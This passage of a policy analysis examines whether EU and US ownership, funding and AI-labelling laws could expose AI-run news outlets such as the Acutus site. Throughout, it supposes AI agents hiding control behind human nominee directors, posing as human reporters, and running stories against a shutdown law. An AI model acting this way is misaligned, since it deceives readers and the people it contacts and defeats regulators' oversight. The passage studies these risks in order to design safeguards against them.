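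A later version of the study could have the bill threaten to shut down the AI owner itself, a threat with no close equivalent for a human owner. Some participants would probably not believe the description, since no outlet is known to belong to an AI. The researchers would have to ask participants at the end whether they believed it, and then explain that the site was invented.

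## Which disclosure rules could expose an AI owner or operator

Readers can take an owner's interests into account only if they know who the owner is. Existing laws are meant to reveal who owns an outlet, who pays for its coverage, whether AI wrote its articles, and whether the "reporter" who emails someone for comment is a person. Legislators wrote most of these laws with human owners in mind, and none appears to require an outlet to reveal that an AI agent controls it. The laws would also have revealed little about Acutus, even though it had people behind it.

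### The owner

The broadest ownership rule is Article 6 of the EU's European Media Freedom Act, which requires news outlets to publish their legal name, contact details, beneficial owners, and the shareholders who can influence their strategy. Outlets must also state how much they earn from state advertising and from advertising by governments outside the EU, according to *Media service provider reporting obligations*, a page by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The act's main duties took effect in August 2025 (European Board for Media Services, 2025).

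The duty falls on "media service providers", which the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines as natural or legal persons with editorial responsibility. An AI agent therefore could not be a provider, but a company run by an agent could, and it would have to name its beneficial owners. Acutus was an American site, so the Act probably did not apply to it. A European equivalent would have had to name its owner, which would have helped to settle whether Novus ran the site. It would not have had to name a drug company or political committee that paid for articles.

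The Act takes its definition of a beneficial owner from the EU's anti-money-laundering rules, which define it as the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. A holding of more than 25% usually counts as ownership. If the company has searched properly and found nobody, it names its senior managers instead. An agent that controlled a company through a hired director could therefore produce a complete entry naming a real person. Registers could close this gap by also requiring companies to name the person who can change the software's instructions, cut off its money and shut it down. A company without such a person would have to say so or make a false statement, which could be an offence.

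Britain began phasing in identity checks for company directors and controlling owners in November 2025. The checks make it harder to register an invented person, but a real person acting as a willing nominee would still pass. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened beneficial ownership registers to everyone. Journalists can still get access by showing a legitimate interest, but ordinary readers have to rely on what the outlet publishes.

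The United States, by contrast, has cut back its disclosure rules. Its Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. An American company behind Acutus would have had nothing to file. The original register was closed to the public, so it could have helped prosecutors but not readers. Restoring it would be most useful for tracing algorithmic entities, because new companies also had to name whoever filed their formation papers, which could lead investigators to the founder of a company now run by software.

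Europe's rule is weaker in practice than in law. The civil liberties network Liberties found in 2026 that most member states had stalled in putting the Media Freedom Act into effect. Ireland already has two ownership databases, and a planned law would make outlets report changes of ownership, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Media ownership databases*. That would help when an outlet is sold but keeps its reputation. Researchers have built a database of who controls leading outlets in all 27 member states, according to Nordicom's *New database maps media ownership in the EU* (2026), but it would be unlikely to include a site as obscure as Acutus.

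The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) notes that governments could adapt existing company or anti-money-laundering registers rather than build new ones. This would save work, but the resulting databases would still be built on the assumption that a human is always in control. The publishers' association ENPA calls state press registries "entirely disproportionate" and prefers outlets to publish the information themselves. Self-publication is safer where a government might use a registry to punish critics, but readers would have to take the owner's word. A database that records owners but can't be used to refuse or remove an outlet would reduce the danger and still let outsiders compare entries.

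### The funder

Acutus's clients mattered at least as much as its owner. Several laws require political funders to identify themselves, but each has a limit that would probably have excluded a site like Acutus.

| Law | What it makes public | Why it would probably miss Acutus |
|---|---|---|
| US campaign finance law | Spending to influence federal elections | It exempts most news stories, and many Acutus articles were about policy |
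| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid lobbying of lawmakers and officials | It doesn't cover attempts to persuade the public |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | Political and publicity work for foreign principals | Acutus has no known foreign client |
| US broadcast sponsorship rules | Who paid for material that a station airs | They don't apply to websites |
| EU political advertising regulation | Who paid for a political message, and how much | Acutus wrote about American politics |

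The press exemption in campaign finance law covers news stories, commentary and editorials unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The Federal Election Commission also asks whether the outlet was acting as a news organisation when it published the material. If Leading the Future had owned Acutus, the site would have lost the exemption. A public relations firm that owned the site and wrote for several clients would have had a stronger claim to the exemption.

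A second gap is that a political committee must report its payments to a vendor but generally does not have to list the people the vendor pays in turn. Leading the Future said a "third-party vendor" had used the Acutus platform, so its filings might show a payment to a consultant and nothing about news articles. Congress could require vendors to tell the committee whom they paid, and require the committee to report any payment for content above a modest sum. This would not require changing the press exemption, because the duty would fall on the buyer of the article.

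The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, is wider because it covers paid attempts to influence legislation as well as elections. It requires a notice identifying the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. If Acutus had published a paid article about a European bill, the regulation would probably have applied. But editorial content is exempt unless a third party pays for it, and an agent that owned a newspaper could fill it with stories against a shutdown law without paying anyone to publish them.

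A rule on conflicts of interest would cover that case better. Under the Media Freedom Act, news outlets must already disclose actual or potential conflicts that might affect their coverage, but they can take whatever measures "they deem appropriate" to do so. A firmer rule could require a notice on any story about a law or company in which the owner or a large funder has a known stake. For example, Axios would have to put a notice on its stories about OpenAI.

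Foreign agent registration can reveal a lot about funding when someone complies with it. Reporters could see the invoices for the Hanover Institute's work because of Piro's filings. The American law exempts domestic news organisations only if US citizens own at least 80% of them and no foreign principal directs or pays for them. A company with no members could not meet the ownership test, but it would need to register only if it acted for a foreign principal. An AI agent pursuing its own goal would have no principal. Enforcement has also weakened because the Justice Department said in February 2025 that it would bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

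### Automation

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires labels on some AI-written news. Journalism Research's *Who has to say it was AI?* turns the rule, Article 50(4), into a series of questions. An outlet must label a text if all of the following are true:

1. The outlet used an AI system to generate or alter the text.
2. It published the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest.
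3. It cannot claim the editorial exemption, which requires human review or editorial control as well as a person or company with editorial responsibility.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed that summer, left it unchanged and gave only the developers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that texts published before August need no label, so nothing Acutus published would have needed one.

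If Acutus had continued publishing, the rule might have applied to it even though it was American. The guidelines cover foreign publishers who foresee that people in the EU will use their content, and Acutus offered its articles to any publisher in the world. It would have struggled to claim the exemption, because it typically published a few seconds after the last fix. The European Commission wants a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of a text and check its facts, and it does not count automated review or a quick approval.

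Redazione Zero would also need a label, because its articles lack human review and Salmeri's acceptance of responsibility does not replace it. An article that an editor has signed off loses the exemption if AI then makes any substantive change to it.

Under the guidelines, the exemption comes with a condition that whoever holds editorial responsibility should publish their identity and contact details where readers can easily find them. An outlet would then have to label its articles or say who answers for them. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the responsible party may be a company instead of a human. A client that only commissions the work has no duty under the rule unless it also decides how to use the AI. A drug company that bought an article from a public relations firm could therefore stay hidden while the firm added the label.

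An agent-controlled outlet would have to label everything it published on public affairs, since no human would review it. The label would tell readers how the outlet made its articles but not who controlled it. If the agent hired a competent editor to check every article, the outlet might no longer need the label. The agent could still decide which stories the outlet covered, even if the editor corrected every factual error.

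The exemption makes more sense for an ordinary newspaper. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, written with AI. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the paper's opinion editor saw no need for a disclosure because the piece expressed Druckenmiller's genuine view. Readers knew whose opinion it was and could look up his interests. A list of his investments would have told them more about possible bias than an AI label.

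Fines are a weak deterrent for the smallest sites. For small businesses, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a site with a turnover of €50,000 could be fined at most €1,500. An influence operation may be willing to run a site that earns nothing. On a literal reading, the maximum fine for that site would be zero, unless regulators counted the turnover of a company behind it.

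Technical marking will not reliably catch publishers who omit the label. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) examines AI-assisted fact-checking and concludes that tracking a text's origin through repeated editing isn't feasible. A voluntary code may help regulators decide where to look, since outlets that haven't signed should expect more questions, but regulators can only question sites they have noticed. About 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, an alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

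### A declaration in return for protection

Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act gives outlets a reason to disclose, because an outlet that makes a declaration to a very large online platform gains some protection against removal of its content. In the declaration, the outlet identifies itself, says that it is editorially independent, accepts oversight by a regulator or a recognised press body, and promises not to publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Before suspending the outlet's content for breaking its terms, the platform normally has to explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply.

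The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) tell platforms to publish the declarations in a machine-readable format. They also recommend a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish humans from software, to stop bots from filing declarations. An AI agent with a human front could ask that person to solve it. Outlets may upload evidence of their independence, but a platform cannot reject a declaration for lacking it.

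The declaration also defines independence narrowly. An outlet must declare itself independent of EU governments, political parties, foreign countries and bodies that foreign countries control or finance. A site serving a drug company, an AI developer or an AI agent with no government behind it could truthfully sign. Adding commercial funders and any software that can overrule the editor would make the declaration much more relevant to capture. A false answer would then give platforms, regulators and fact-checkers a specific claim to investigate.

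Acutus would have lost little by refusing to declare, because Article 18 protects a site's presence on platforms, where Acutus had almost no audience. A captor that bought a popular title and wanted to keep its readers would have a stronger incentive to declare.

### New York's news bill

New York's legislature passed a more direct labelling rule with bipartisan support in June 2026, as TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* reports. The FAIR News Act would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it and had not announced a decision by early December. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) says no other state has a law on how newsrooms use AI.

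The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) covers anything accessible in New York, so it would apply to a site like Acutus wherever its operators lived. The bill sets penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. Pangram classified about 65 Acutus articles as fully AI-generated. If a court treated each as a separate offence, the penalties could reach about $321,000.

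The attorney general could subpoena contracts and bank records, which might reveal more than the label. Johnston, who had no such power, could only infer who backed Acutus. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) quotes Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, who warns that officials could use such powers to skew public debate. The bill also lets courts issue injunctions, which he thinks could halt publication. An unlabelled article under investigation might be one that criticised the attorney general.

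The bill exempts any content that is eligible for copyright. American law protects only human authorship, so an outlet without people would clearly need labels. An article that a person has rewritten may qualify for copyright, depending on the facts. The Acutus articles that were only partly AI-generated might have been exempt for that reason. The bill also does not define "substantially", so an honest editor might not know whether a translated interview needs a notice.

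A constitutional challenge would have a good chance of succeeding. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A label is a smaller intrusion than a reply, but it still makes a newspaper print words the state has chosen. In November Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI systems warn users about errors, reportedly in part because of free-speech concerns (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it covered all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic work. The news bill is narrower, so her veto is only modest evidence of what she will do with it.

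### The agent that asks for an interview

Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers automated requests for comment. It requires companies that provide interactive AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, agents should also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". For a newsroom, that would mean naming the publisher as well as disclosing that the reporter is an AI.

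An agent sending the "Michael Chen" email to someone in Brussels today would probably have to identify itself. Whoever built the reporter agent for the site would be responsible, even if the underlying model came from another company. The operator could avoid the duty by properly reviewing each message and sending it as the main correspondent, but merely being able to step in would not be enough. A court might reject the guidelines' requirement to name the principal, because the Act itself mentions only disclosing that the system is AI.

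American rules don't cover most emails of this kind. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Chen was doing neither, since he wanted a comment on a bill in the Tennessee legislature. A 2025 law in Maine covers chatbots in trade and commerce. Rules on automated phone calls are stricter, because the Federal Communications Commission decided in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A caller using an artificial voice must say at the start who is responsible for the call. Chen worked only in writing, so this rule would not have applied to him either.

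Lawmakers could extend the principle to any automated request that a publication sends to a person it may write about. The publication would have to disclose that an AI wrote the message, identify itself and give contact details for someone who could correct the story. This would add two sentences to an email without restricting what the publication prints. It would also have given John Sherman's clients someone to call before they decided whether to keep working with him.

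### Proposals that have to work against liars

A dishonest operator would ignore that rule or name a person who doesn't exist. The same objection applies to every disclosure proposal. A rule can still help if lies are easy to detect, if lying carries a penalty, or if honest outlets comply so widely that an outlet that discloses nothing looks suspicious.

**Rules could require each outlet to name a responsible human.** Germany already requires journalistic websites to name someone the authorities can prosecute. A captor could still hire a front, but the front would have something to lose, and a reporter could visit them. The person named should have real power over the outlet. *How Italy's journalists' association is regulating AIs* (Puliafito, 2025) criticises the Italian Order of Journalists for placing responsibility for AI on individual journalists, because publishers usually decide how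 to use it. In November 2026, Puliafito discussed the case of "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter whose doctorate had been removed. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes his complaint that "nobody in the room has a name on the door".

A post on a European Commission discussion site, *Article 50 Needs a Verifiable "Who"*, proposes tying published content to a verified human author. This would prevent invented reporters like Bloom, but it would do less against capture, because a real author can write for a hidden client. For an AI-run newsroom, verifying a publisher who can change the AI's instructions would be more useful than verifying the author.

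Even if readers ignore a published model name, researchers could use it to see how many outlets depend on the same model and to test that model for a trained leaning. A published charter may leave out private instructions, but publishers could make later changes detectable by releasing a cryptographic fingerprint of their full instructions each day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and altering the text changes the code. In a dispute, an auditor could use the fingerprint to check that the publisher had handed over the original version. The auditor would also need the logs, because the fingerprint alone would not prove that the agents had used those instructions.

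**Identifiers for agents.** An agent could attach a digital signature to its messages, which the recipient's software would match to a company in a public directory. Signatures would stop a fraudster from impersonating an established AI-run newsroom. They would not have exposed Chen, who claimed to be human and could have sent unsigned email like everyone else. Someone who receives such a request is better protected by a staff list on the publication's own site and a telephone number that a person answers.

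A disclosure rule could require chatbots to show who owns and funds the outlets they cite. A chatbot that cited the Hanover Institute, for example, could say beside the link that Israel's government pays for the institute's work. That information is already in a public filing, and the web's common data vocabulary has a field where news organisations can describe their owners and funding. But outlets fill in this field themselves. Acutus described itself to AI systems as "independent journalism", and a chatbot that repeated such claims would be helping the captor. AI companies should therefore take the data from official registers where possible, show when somebody last checked it and say plainly when the owner is unknown.

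**Voluntary certification.** The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by Reporters Without Borders, asks outlets to publish information about their ownership, revenue and editorial methods. An independent auditor can then certify them against its standard. Because certification is voluntary, its value depends on how many honest outlets take part. Suppose 10 of 100 sites are captured and only one of them manages to get certified:

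| Honest sites certified | Uncertified honest sites | Uncertified captured sites | Chance that an uncertified site is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 90 | 72 | 9 | 11% |
| 81 of 90 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

With low participation, readers learn almost nothing from a missing certificate, since 10% of all the sites were captured to begin with. With high participation, a missing certificate is a serious warning, but this also hurts the nine honest sites without certificates, which may be small, new or unable to afford the audit. The one captured site with a certificate benefits because it looks safer than before. An auditor can confirm that an outlet has a corrections policy, but would have trouble discovering that it drops one story a year for its owner.

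Of these proposals, requiring a named human and using ownership data from registers would do the most to expose an AI owner, because outsiders can check the resulting claims without the outlet's help. Certification and charters are better suited to helping honest AI-run newsrooms earn trust.

### Small outlets and anonymous writers

Disclosure rules can hurt people who have nothing to do with capture. R Street argues that national outlets can hire staff to deal with New York's labelling rule, while local ones may stop using AI. The penalties make this plausible, since a small newsroom that misjudged "substantially" in 200 articles could owe $996,000 if a court fined it for each one. If it stopped using AI, it might lose coverage of council meetings that no reporter has time to attend.

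Some writers also need to hide their names. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving her name off, but the Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that the state could not punish her. A law requiring every website that discusses politics to name its author would probably fail under that ruling. It would also expose people who write about an employer or a violent neighbour.

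Courts are more willing to accept disclosure rules when money is involved. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made the sponsors of certain election advertisements identify themselves. But a later case shows that the burden must fall on the right party. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required online platforms, including newspapers' websites, to publish details of the political advertisements they carried and keep records for the state. Several newspapers sued, and in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The judges observed that the Russian operation had relied mainly on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover.

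A rule aimed at Acutus could repeat this mistake by labelling every newsroom that uses AI while leaving the client unnamed. Making the duty to disclose depend on payment would be safer. A blogger who spends only small sums of their own money could remain anonymous, whether or not they use AI to write. Anyone who sells favourable coverage, or buys it above a set amount, would have to disclose the deal. If a writer for a paid site faces a real threat, the site could name its funder without naming the writer.

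Governments can also attach disclosure to a benefit. Since 1912, American newspapers that want cheaper postage have had to publish the names of their owners and mark paid articles as advertisements. The Supreme Court upheld these rules in *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913) as conditions of a postal privilege. New York gives local news organisations about $30 million a year in payroll tax credits and could ask recipients to name their owners and main funders. An anonymous critic could decline the money and keep publishing, and so could a wealthy captor. This approach is therefore fairer than a general mandate but less complete.

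### Whether disclosure is enough

Some of the best-documented captors did not need much secrecy. French viewers could easily find out that Bolloré controlled CNews, and readers of Israel Hayom knew that Adelson supported Netanyahu. Disclosure informs people but leaves the owner with the same outlets and the same reasons to bend their coverage. If most readers overlook a notice, as they did in the experiments on sponsored articles, a captor can obey every rule described here and lose very little influence. On this view, the law should limit what an owner may control.

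Besley and Prat's model gives some support to the argument for ownership limits, because allowing each owner only one title keeps up the number of owners that anyone trying to capture the media has to pay. If one owner held all twelve titles in a market, disclosing that owner's name would not make any of them independent. Limits also work even if readers never check who owns the site they are reading.

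Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act requires EU member states to assess whether a media merger would harm pluralism or editorial independence. Finland gave this task to its communications agency in 2025, while France still had no draft law, according to CMPF's *Annex MPM 2026 on EMFA Article 22* (2026). French campaigners challenged the delay in the country's highest administrative court, which rejected their request in March 2026. Britain has a stricter rule for foreign states, which may hold small passive stakes in newspapers but may not control them. A legislature could similarly limit AI agents' control by requiring every news company to have a human who can overrule its software.

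An authority can't enforce an ownership limit against an owner it hasn't identified. An agent that used twelve nominees would appear to be twelve small buyers, each within the limit. The weaknesses of beneficial ownership registers would therefore weaken ownership limits too. The limits would also have done nothing about Acutus, which was a new site and not a merger, and they wouldn't help if twelve independent owners relied on the same model. To address that, a competition authority would have to count models as well as owners, which it could do only if outlets disclosed which models they used.

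Limits are also more dangerous than disclosure rules if a government abuses them. Fujimori's government used Peru's rule against foreign owners to take Channel 2 from Baruch Ivcher. A government with the power to decide that an outlet is under AI control could use it against a critical site whose editor relied heavily on agents. An unfounded disclosure demand would take up the site's time and leave it with legal fees, but a false finding about its owner could close it. Imposing a limit should therefore require a court's decision, and the government should have to show that no human can overrule the software.

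There is a good case for ownership limits on people who own many established titles, because public knowledge of who they are has done little to restrain them. The case is weaker for a small AI-run site with a hidden client, where the main problem is the missing information. Requiring human control is a middle option between disclosure and ownership limits. Existing AI-run newsrooms could comply easily, since founders such as Merket and Salmeri can already stop their systems. An agent could still hire a compliant person as a front, but that person would have a legal duty to understand what they controlled and could not plead ignorance of who was giving the orders.
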